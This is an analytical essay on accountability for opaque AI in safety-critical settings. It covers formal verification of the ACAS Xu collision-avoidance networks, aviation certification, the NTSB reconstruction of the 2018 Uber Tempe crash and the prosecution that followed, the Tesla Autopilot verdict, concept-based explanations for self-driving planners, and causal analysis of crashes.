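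| Consistent advisories in a particular region (six rules) | 1 for each | 4 proved, 1 violated, 1 timed out |

The 41 proofs in the top row took about 110 hours in total and more than 1.5 million case splits.

One violation revealed a real mistake. When the aircraft were far apart vertically and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should have advised either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network advised neither and disagreed with the table. Simulations had already indicated this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

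Thirty-five networks violated the other rule because they had a strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory. After telling a drone to turn, they might go on doing so when the intruder was far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behavior later turned out to be acceptable. That may well be right, but it means people gave up the rule after 35 networks had failed it. A regulator would want to know who made that decision and why, and she could ask about it without understanding the networks' weights.

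Rounding errors could also make these proofs wrong. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It regularly checks that errors haven't built up, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. They also did not prove that a drone following the advisories would avoid a collision. To prove this, they suggest combining their method with work by Jeannin and others, who analysed an ACAS X table to find situations in which collisions cannot occur.

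### Larger networks

*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, the type used to read X-rays, and still cites the ACAS Xu result as a sign that the technique could work on real-world networks. Other verification programs now handle far larger networks than those of 2017, often by calculating bounds on each unit's output instead of checking each case. But they mostly prove that small changes to one particular input won't change the network's answer.

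Katz and colleagues had already checked this property, called local robustness, for five situations on one ACAS Xu network. In one of them, changing each input by up to 0.025 on the scale they used could not change the advisory, but changes of up to 0.05 could. They also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once, which requires comparing two copies of the network, and succeeded only on small networks.

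The other obstacle is writing the rule, and faster computers would not remove it. An engineer can easily state "the intruder is directly ahead" as limits on an angle and a distance, but nobody can say which combinations of an X-ray's 150,528 brightness values count as pneumonia. If someone could, there would be little need to train a network. An engineer can prove that slightly brightening one X-ray won't change the network's diagnosis, but can't prove that the diagnosis was right.

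### What a proof adds to accountability

A proof lets a manufacturer make a definite claim to the regulator and be held accountable for it, such as that the network will never report "clear of conflict" when the intruder is within certain limits directly ahead. The regulator can have someone else repeat the check and can ask whether the limits were wide enough. Distributional shift can't undermine this claim as it undermined the X-ray results, because the claim holds for every input in the range, however rare. But the proof covers only how the network responds to its inputs, not whether those inputs are accurate. If a faulty sensor reports the intruder as two miles further away than it is, the drone may hit it even if the network satisfies every rule.

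If there is a collision, verification can also help answer one question a regulator would ask, which is whether slightly different readings would have changed the harmful decision. An investigator could check all small changes instead of only the few she had time to try. But she would not learn why the network advised "weak left". She could know that it would have given the same advice with the intruder 50 feet further away and still not know what about the encounter led to that advice, or whether it was a good reason to turn.

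A proof also can't cover a rule that nobody wrote, which is an example of the incompleteness that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe. If engineers forget to specify that the drone should not swing back and forth between left and right, they won't find out from Reluplex that it does. In the pneumonia project, a verifier could have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but only if someone had thought to check.

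Even so, verification weakens the premise that, to answer for a harmful decision, someone must know why the system made it. A manufacturer that chose sensible rules, proved that the system follows them and published the list has justified much of its own conduct. If the drone then crashes without breaking any of them, the question is whether a competent team would have included the missing rule, and a court can hear expert evidence on that.

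### Why certification resists trained weights

Aviation regulators examine how a company developed its software and how well that software performs. The main software standard, DO-178C, assumes that engineers write requirements before code. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each part of the code back to a requirement, so that the program contains only what the requirements call for. According to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it satisfies each one.

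Suppose a drone is required to turn hard right when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. In conventional software, an engineer can point to the lines that do this. The code that runs a neural network is short and easy to trace, but it only multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero. The same code would run a network trained for any other purpose. The turn depends on the network's weights, nearly all of which may contribute to every advisory.

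Verification can supply half of what is missing. Katz and colleagues proved this rule for one of their networks, so a manufacturer could show that the network meets the requirement without finding the part responsible. Verification can't supply the other half, which is to show what a particular weight is for and that the network does nothing beyond its requirements. The manufacturer could try to add requirements until they determined the advisory in every situation, but it would then have written something like the table that the network was supposed to replace.

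The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) states on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assuring the safety of machine-learning systems cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on work done between 2021 and 2024, finds great potential for these systems in uses such as collision avoidance, but uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

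ACAS Xu may not need a neural network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes the system as still using large tables and proposes shrinking them with binary decision diagrams, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. If a diagram can reproduce the table exactly and still fit on the drone's computer, the designers can keep the table's justification for every advisory. Rudin would presumably prefer this approach, since the network's only purpose was to save memory.

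### Where regulators stand in late 2026

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, which cover systems that assist people or work with them. The public could comment until March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to the comments. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

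EASA is also preparing guidance for more independent systems. In June it released a draft on "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

EASA's framework includes explainability. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes transparency and explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. This does not require anyone to be able to interpret the network's weights. How much explanation a system needs depends on the safety and operational context. A manufacturer could provide much of this information through test results, a description of the conditions the system can handle, and a list of proved rules. The argument from opacity also requires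 a reason for each harmful decision.

The same paper suggests questions for authorities to put to applicants, including who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. EASA leaves the answer to the authorities and applicants, but it warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and asks whether the role expected of that person is realistic when something goes wrong.

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been working since 2019 on a standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE opened a draft to public comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from that month listed a publication target of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but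 the committee's page listed 31 December 2026 (EUROCAE, *WG-114*). The standard still appeared to be a draft in early October 2026.

EUROCAE's page also describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is misleading for the networks in this section. Once its weights are fixed after training, a network like those for ACAS Xu always gives the same output for the same input. Slides by the FAA (2024) distinguish "learned" AI, which has finished training and is deterministic, from "learning" AI, which can keep changing in operation. Matthias's worry about machines that keep changing after they are sold applies only to learning AI.

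The slides summarise the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024. It is a plan for developing methods of approval and sets no binding requirements. Its principles are to use existing regulation as far as possible, proceed in small steps, and treat AI as an engineering tool rather than a person. Applicants must demonstrate that the AI complies. This helps accountability because a company must answer for the system, regardless of how well anyone can explain the network's weights.

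Products have come more slowly than their makers hoped. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, wrote that the first approvals might come within 12 months, first for systems that warn of runway overruns and then for systems that detect other aircraft. But the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association reported in October 2025 that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation, and there was no public sign of such an approval by early October 2026. The FDA's long list of authorised devices shows that medicine has moved faster, although many of those devices carry less risk than an aircraft's controls.

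The leading candidates come from Daedalean, whose camera systems spot nearby aircraft and alert the pilot. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reports that the FAA and EASA are examining two versions together, one for aeroplanes and one for helicopters, and that both are to be certified to level C. Aviation software is graded by the effect a failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). At level C, a failure might noticeably reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload, but it shouldn't bring the aircraft down by itself. The pilot may still see an aircraft that a Daedalean system misses, but a drone that follows a wrong advisory from an ACAS Xu network has no pilot on board to notice the error.

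## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and who answered for it

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber vehicle operator, was on board and was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for 20 months and worked out, to a fraction of a second, what the software had been doing, but it never fully explained why the software failed to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle.

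### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own software and sensors, including radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software first labelled each nearby object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on the label. For example, it generally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an "other" no goal, so it treated the object as stationary. Finally, it planned the car's path around these predictions.

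Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Suppose the lidar detects an object 6 metres to the left of the car's lane and, half a second later, 5.3 metres to the left. The two positions give a speed of 1.4 metres per second, a walking pace, so the object will reach the lane in about 3.8 seconds. But if the label changes between the two readings, the software treats the object as new, with a position of 5.3 metres and no known speed or direction.

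This happened repeatedly with Herzberg, who was crossing from the left at a place without a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane and stationary, alternating |
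| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Most times the software changed its label for Herzberg, it treated her as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, it treated her as traffic moving alongside the car. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, so the software did not brake. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it registered an emergency.

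The software then waited one second before responding. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert Vasquez when the delay began. Once it ended, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. By then it could not, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

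The logged speeds allow a rough check on how much the delay mattered. When the emergency began, the car was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22.3 metres from Herzberg. To stop within a distance d from a speed v, a car needs a steady deceleration of v²/2d:

19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 metres per second squared

Uber had capped the software's braking at 7 m/s², although police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly braking could increase, so reaching the cap would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. Removing only the delay would have done little except sound the alarm a second earlier. Most of the time available to brake had already passed while the software was predicting the wrong path.

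Video from inside the car shows Vasquez looking down from about 6 seconds before the impact until about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react, enough to avoid the crash.

### What the logs could explain

Investigators could follow all this because Uber had divided the driving among separate parts of the software, which passed each other named results, such as "bicycle" and "static", and the system recorded those results with their times. The pneumonia models were similarly easier to check because a person had already turned the X-rays into named findings.

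The evidence also depended on Uber's cooperation. Uber supplied the data and, at the NTSB's request, a playback of what the sensors had registered. The group behind the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* consisted of one NTSB investigator, Uber's chief of staff for the project and an adviser from Volvo. Investigators found that the car's movements in Uber's data matched those on Volvo's own recorders. They could not check the labels and predicted paths in the same way, because Volvo's hazard-detection system had been off.

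These records let the NTSB explain why the car didn't brake in time. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software did not predict that Herzberg would be in the car's path. Its predictions were wrong because it discarded her earlier positions and expected anything it classified as a vehicle or bicycle to follow the lane. It then waited to brake because Uber wanted to avoid false alarms. Each of these problems resulted from a design decision that someone at Uber made and could be asked to justify.

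The records don't show why the labels kept changing. The NTSB notes that the system relied on machine learning and that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system, but it doesn't say what in the sensor data led to "vehicle" at one moment and "other" at the next. In one sentence of its report, the NTSB says the software failed to label Herzberg a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. Elsewhere, it says the software could label people as pedestrians away from crosswalks but didn't assign them a goal of crossing. The missing crosswalk is therefore a better explanation for a wrong prediction than for a wrong label. The bicycle may have confused the software, but the log alone isn't enough to tell.

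Uber fixed much of the problem without this explanation. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake in an emergency without the delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a later version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 metres and began braking more than 4 seconds before the time of the original impact. An engineer who knows that labels are unreliable can design the rest of the car to tolerate mistakes, even if she can't say what causes them.

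### Who faced consequences

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risk poorly, supervising operators weakly and failing to deal with their overreliance on automation, and it traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The state had no process for reviewing such tests before they began.

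In Bovens's terms, the NTSB was a forum for Uber. It questioned the company, obtained its records and judged its conduct harshly. But the NTSB doesn't assign blame or decide liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Any consequences had to come from elsewhere. Arizona's governor had Uber's testing suspended eight days after the crash, and Fortune (2019) reported that the company settled with Herzberg's family and ended its Arizona programme.

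Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with the company before. Polk (2019) announced her decision in a letter to that office eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. The law firm Jones Day (2019) quotes her finding of "no basis for criminal liability" and notes that her office gave no further reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the difficulty of explaining the software played any part.

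Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Billeaud (2023), in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, reports that her lawyer asked for a lighter sentence and said Uber should share the blame, because a crash was bound to happen once the company put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

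The two sides also disagreed about what she had been looking at. The authorities said she was watching a television show, *The Voice*, on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another phone on her knee. She had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no input from her at the time. The camera showed the direction of her gaze but not what was on the screen. Investigators could ask her for her reasons, which they couldn't do with a network, but they needed other records to check her answer.

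### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator takes the blame, and this protects the system and the company that built it.

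Much of the NTSB's evidence fits the idea. Uber originally put two people in each car, but in autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, which let it test more cars. It filmed every operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, even though earlier checks had caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The NTSB cited a large body of research finding that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

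But she had more control than the metaphor suggests. She could have braked at any time, and Uber had trained her to watch for people crossing the road. She spent 34% of her driving time that night looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the case, raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond, but a driver watching the road would not have needed it.

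So Vasquez was not simply a scapegoat, but it is troubling that only she was prosecuted when the NTSB had found that Uber's safety culture helped create the conditions for her distraction. That finding agrees with Raji and Dobbe's reading of the crash. The lack of an explanation for the software's labels doesn't account for why only she was prosecuted, because the evidence about staffing, cameras and supervision was all in ordinary language.

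### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury divided responsibility differently for an April 2019 crash in Key Largo. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

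In August 2025, jurors found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, so the distracted driver did not bear all the responsibility. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the awards as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

Part of the case concerned what Tesla had told its customers. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the name "Autopilot" misled people. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla argued that the jury should not have heard Elon Musk's public claims about the system, but Judge Beth Bloom rejected this when she upheld the verdict in February 2026. Jurors can judge whether a company oversold its product without knowing how its networks recognise a parked car.

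The plaintiffs had more trouble getting vehicle data than the NTSB had in Tempe. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, and that a specialist working for the plaintiffs later recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied acting improperly. The problem was access to the data rather than opacity, but lack of access can also keep evidence from a court.

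Tesla has appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July. The Chamber, which supports Tesla, objects to the size of the punitive award and to what it sees as a new duty to adopt safety features that are not industry standard. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict overturned. Failing that, they want the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation, or about $128 million.

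### Kroll's objection

Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, thinks that calling systems inscrutable gives the people who build and release them an excuse. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that software is fundamentally understandable because people build it for a purpose and make choices and assumptions as they do. Others can examine those choices, as well as the system's inputs and outputs, even if they can't follow every step between. Whoever releases a system has decided that it is fit for some use. If it isn't, Kroll would call the release malpractice.

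Negligence means, roughly, causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. To prove that Uber was negligent in the Tempe crash, someone would want to show that the company could have foreseen the danger, that a precaution was available, and that the precaution would probably have helped.

| Uber's choice | Evidence that it could have done better | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Giving pedestrians no goal of crossing away from crosswalks | It trained operators to expect such pedestrians | Revised software avoided the crash in Uber's simulation |
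| Switching off Volvo's emergency braking | It made the two systems work together after the crash | Volvo's system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulated versions |
| Using one operator per car | It had previously used two | A second person might have seen Herzberg or kept Vasquez off her phone |
| Rarely checking the videos | It had already caught operators using phones | Regular checks might have exposed Vasquez's habits |

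Nobody has to explain the labels to use this evidence. It isn't conclusive, since Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and nobody can test what would have happened that night with a second operator. No court weighed it against Uber either, because the company settled and prosecutors declined to charge it. A criminal case would also have needed stronger proof than a civil one. Still, the evidence supports Kroll's view that investigators can judge design, testing and supervision while part of the software remains opaque. So does the Tesla verdict, though an appeals court may yet overturn it.

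Kroll's objection is harder to apply to a careful company. Uber made so many obvious mistakes that nobody needed to look for a subtle one. Suppose another company keeps two attentive operators in each car, leaves the emergency brakes on and tests for years, but its car still kills someone because a network mislabels her. A court might find no fault in the company's conduct, and the victim's family might suspect a defect in the network but be unable to prove it. European lawmakers have tried to reduce this difficulty with new rules of proof.

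Kroll could reply that the company must still justify its decision to release the car. If it can't predict when its network will mislabel people, it needs other evidence that the car is safe enough, and releasing the car without that evidence would be negligent. This reply keeps the company accountable, but it also partly concedes the argument from opacity. For some uses, a company may be unable to gather enough evidence about a network it doesn't understand. It should then keep the network off the road because it can't show the car is safe, not because nobody could answer for a crash.

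The design of the software also affects how much investigators can learn after a crash. If Uber had used a learned planner, a single network that chooses the car's path directly, there might have been no record of the label changing from "vehicle" to "bicycle" and no written rule about discarding earlier positions for the NTSB to criticise. Investigators could still have found the missing second operator and the disabled brakes, but they would have known much less about why the car kept going.

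## A self-driving car that shows the concepts behind its decisions

The NTSB could reconstruct the Uber car's last six seconds because separate parts of the software passed each other named results. Newer designs often leave out this step. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), a paper on explaining such designs, contrasts the older arrangement of separate perception, prediction and planning with "end-to-end" driving, in which one network takes in camera images and a general command and determines how to drive. A car could log all of the huge number of intermediate values the network computes, but none of them stands for "bicycle" or "stationary".

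Some self-driving cars keep a separate perception system and use a neural network only for planning. Their logs record which objects the car detected, but not which of them affected its path. Researchers at MIT and Motional, a robotaxi developer, modified a planner of this kind to choose its path based on a short list of named concepts, such as "close to cyclist". They call the result a Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the work on 2 September 2026.

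### From scene to path

The original planner works in five steps.

1. The perception system supplies a description of the scene, s, which lists the road users along with the map and the route.
2. A trajectory generator proposes several candidate paths, τ₁ to τₖ.
3. A scene encoder, H, condenses the scene into a list of numbers, h = H(s).
4. A second encoder, E, combines that list with each path in turn: zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ).
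5. A reward layer, R, turns each result into a single score, rᵢ = R(zᵢ), and the car follows the path with the highest score.

The score measures how closely a path resembles what a human driver would do. The researchers trained the planner on 80 hours of expert driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a scoring rule from examples of good behaviour. An engineer can say that the car stopped because the stopping path scored highest, but she can't explain that score because nobody can interpret the numbers in zᵢ.

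CW-Net replaces the reward layer with two new layers:

cᵢ = C(zᵢ)
r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

The concept classifier, C, produces one number for each named type of scene. The new reward layer, R′, computes the score only from those numbers. In a hypothetical example with two paths and two concepts, R′ might double the number for "approaching stopped vehicle" and subtract the number for "close to another vehicle".

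| Path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Stop | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The car stops. The stopped-vehicle concept caused the stop in the sense that the car would carry on without it. If an engineer set the concept's numbers to zero, the scores would become −0.4 for carrying on and −0.5 for stopping.

Kenny and colleagues train both new layers together and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The classifier learns from scenes with labels such as "approaching stopped vehicle". The reward layer learns to pick the same path as the original planner, using a cross-entropy loss. The loss calculation converts the scores into probabilities and penalises the network by −log p, where p is the probability of the original planner's path. In the example, stopping has a probability of e^1.1/(e^1.1 + e^0.2), or about 0.71.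 If the original planner also stopped, the penalty is about 0.34, and it shrinks as the probability approaches 1.

### How faithful the explanation is

Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, calls these explanations "causally faithful" because the system that makes the final decision uses only the concepts. Unlike a saliency map, CW-Net's concepts are part of the planner that drives the car. This largely answers Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another.

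But the guarantee covers only the choice between candidate paths. The trajectory generator produces those paths without using the concepts, so if every path it produces involves braking, the car will brake whatever the concepts are.

The dashboard display can also mislead. It shows the concepts for the chosen path as percentages, so the driver in the example would see 80% for a stopped vehicle and 50% for a nearby one. He might reasonably think that both contributed to the decision to stop, although the nearby vehicle counted slightly against it.

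A harder problem is that the numbers may not mean what their names suggest. On scenes kept out of training, the classifier's average precision was 23% and its average recall 77%. It found about three-quarters of the scenes to which a concept applied, but when it reported a concept, it was usually wrong. In simulations on nuPlan, a standard driving benchmark, CW-Net still performed within 1% of the original planner on every measure. Since the final layer drives that well using numbers that match their labels so poorly, the numbers probably carry information that their names don't describe. A unit called "approaching stopped vehicle" may respond to several situations in which human drivers slow down, only some of which involve a stopped vehicle.

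MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that CW-Net learned from 130 million example scenes and that the size of this dataset lets it identify concepts accurately. The accuracy claim is hard to reconcile with the preprint's error rates, unless the published version's are much lower.

### The cone, the parked cars and the cyclist

The preprint describes road tests on a closed course or private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, with a support engineer and a researcher also in the car. (Tomov says the team also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas.)

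The car kept stopping next to a traffic cone in one place, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the reading for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose sharply just before each stop, although no vehicle was ahead. When the team took the cone away, the car still stopped in the same place, with almost the same pattern of speed and concept readings.

This shows that the car didn't need the cone to stop, but it is weaker evidence that the named concept caused the stop. Something else at that spot could have raised the concept's reading and separately slowed the car. A more direct test would suppress the concept and check whether the car drives on. *Driving the Wrong Way* checks its explanations with this kind of intervention, switching off individual components inside an end-to-end network.

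The car also got stuck just before a passenger pick-up area. The driver thought the area was the cause, but the display showed "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. When he manually drove the car further from them and switched self-driving back on, the reading fell and the car moved off. For this test the team used a variant of CW-Net with the concept classifier running in parallel, which makes the explanation less faithful than in the main design. Moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else, so this test distinguishes the two explanations less clearly than removing the cone did.

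The cyclist case matters most for safety. The car stopped for a cyclist every time, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. Anyone watching only the car's behavior would have concluded that it handled cyclists well. The driver noticed the low percentage and gradually became more cautious, switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

A later analysis supported his caution. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and chose paths that would have hit this one. The car stopped only because separate, rule-based safety systems overrode the planner. Tests that recorded only whether the car stopped would have made it look as if the planner had stopped it. The log of detected objects would also have been misleading, since it included a cyclist that the planner did not take into account.

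The display showed that something was wrong, but not what. A reading below 1% could have meant that either the planner or the concept classifier was missing cyclists. Elsewhere in the preprint, Kenny and colleagues suggest that the training data may have had too few scenes with cyclists, or that part of the training method may not have worked. Engineers had to examine the planner's inputs to find the fault.

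### The online study

Kenny and colleagues then recreated the three situations for 120 people online. One group saw CW-Net's explanation of each event, while the other saw a generic explanation so that both had a similar amount to take in. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief about each event, such as that the cone had stopped the car.

People who had seen CW-Net's explanations gave an average rating of 3.37 (SD 1.63), compared with 5.46 (SD 0.89) in the other group. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The preprint reports an effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.58, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

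The size of the effect is less impressive given what the study measured. Only one group had learned of an alternative cause, so their ratings were likely to differ. A false explanation might have lowered the ratings just as much. Clinicians in the Jabbour trial, for example, followed a biased model. The ratings also don't show whether anyone would have braked sooner. MIT News reports that later, larger online studies, based on real scenes from Las Vegas, found that the explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict what a car would do. Predicting the car's behavior is closer to what a driver needs to do, though these participants weren't driving either.

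### Reading the display while driving

Three situations on closed sites provide little evidence about driving in general. Tomov says the planner was an early experimental version with notable gaps, so it may have made more surprising stops that needed explaining than a finished product would. The tests also don't show that the method would work as well on an end-to-end network, which has no separate description of the scene for the planner to use.

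Attention may be the bigger obstacle. The safety driver learned about the cyclist problem by approaching the same hazard repeatedly, with two other people in the car, whereas an ordinary driver may meet it only once. Chemello (2026), in *New MIT Study Explores Improving Autonomous Driving Tech*, lists Super Cruise, BlueCruise and Autopilot among the hands-free systems whose drivers must still pay attention. A screen of changing percentages gives those drivers another reason to look away from the road, which is how the operator in Tempe missed a pedestrian. At 23% precision, many of the readings would also be false, and drivers might soon learn to ignore them.

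The display therefore seems more useful for teaching people a car's general weaknesses than for helping them in an emergency. Engineers can learn about those weaknesses before the car goes on sale, when they have time to replay the readings. Kenny and colleagues also suggest that test engineers could use the explanations to give more precise feedback to the people improving the planner.

### Searching backwards from a crash

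CW-Net has to be in the car before anything goes wrong. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) start from the crash instead and leave the network a black box. Their method uses actual causality, a theory of what caused one particular event rather than what tends to cause events of that kind.

Under a simple test of causation, one thing caused an event if the event would not have happened without it. This test fails when there are two sufficient causes. Suppose two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest, and either match would have burned it down. If only one of them had been absent, the forest would still have burned, so the test counts neither as a cause. Actual causality counts both as causes. It also assigns each a degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group of causes that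 would have to change to prevent the outcome. Preventing the fire means stopping both arsonists, so each has a responsibility of 1/2.

Elimelech and colleagues applied this to a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. After a crash, the method removes obstacles and reruns the simulation to find the smallest set that still produces the same crash. It ignores obstacles that the car never observed. If the car hits a different obstacle in a rerun, that counts as a different crash, because the aim is to explain the original one.

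Trying every combination of obstacles soon takes too many simulation runs, since ten observed obstacles already have 1,024 combinations. The researchers therefore ran a random sample of changed scenes, used the results to estimate each obstacle's responsibility, and tried the highest-ranked obstacles first. A final step can trim the set they find. They tested the methods on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. For the versions that used 200 samples, the table gives the median number of simulation runs and, in brackets, the median number of obstacles in the explanation.

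| Obstacles on track | Every combination | Guided search with trimming | Guided search only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 (2) | 237 (2) | 205 (5) |
| 9 | 192 (2.5) | 342 (2.5) | 206 (6) |
| 12 | 1,024 (3) | 335 (3) | 207 (7) |
| 15 | 1,152 (3) | 399 (3) | 207 (7.5) |

With trimming, the guided search found a smallest explanation in every case, but at best it cut the number of runs by about two-thirds, and on simple tracks it needed more. King's College London's *Driverless cars are on the rise now we know why they crash* claims savings of "orders of magnitude". The closest result came from a version without trimming, which used 100 samples and cut the number of runs from 1,152 to 109, about tenfold. Its typical explanation included 9.5 of the 15 obstacles, which doesn't narrow them down much.

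*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, allows obstacles to move as well as disappear. It defines an obstacle's responsibility as 1/(1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest change to the scene that involves the obstacle and prevents the crash. In one example, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the crash, so the older measure gave all five a responsibility of 1. The new measure gave one of them 0.90, because a change of only about 0.11 on the paper's scale was enough, and another 0.36, for a change of about 1.78. The three highest-ranked obstacles were the ones that could reproduce the crash by themselves. In two driving simulators, the new ranking generally led to an explanation in fewer runs than the old one.

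The MIT and Motional team did something similar by hand when they removed the cone. The car still stopped, so the cone was not needed to explain the stop. King's method would only have shown them which objects mattered, whereas CW-Net suggested what the planner had mistaken the scene for. Combining the two could have helped in Tempe, where nobody established why the labels kept changing. With Uber's software and a good enough simulator, an investigator could have removed Herzberg's bicycle from the scene and checked whether the software then labelled her a pedestrian. But real sensor recordings are much harder to edit than circles on a track, and the method assumes that rerunning an unchanged scene always gives the same result.

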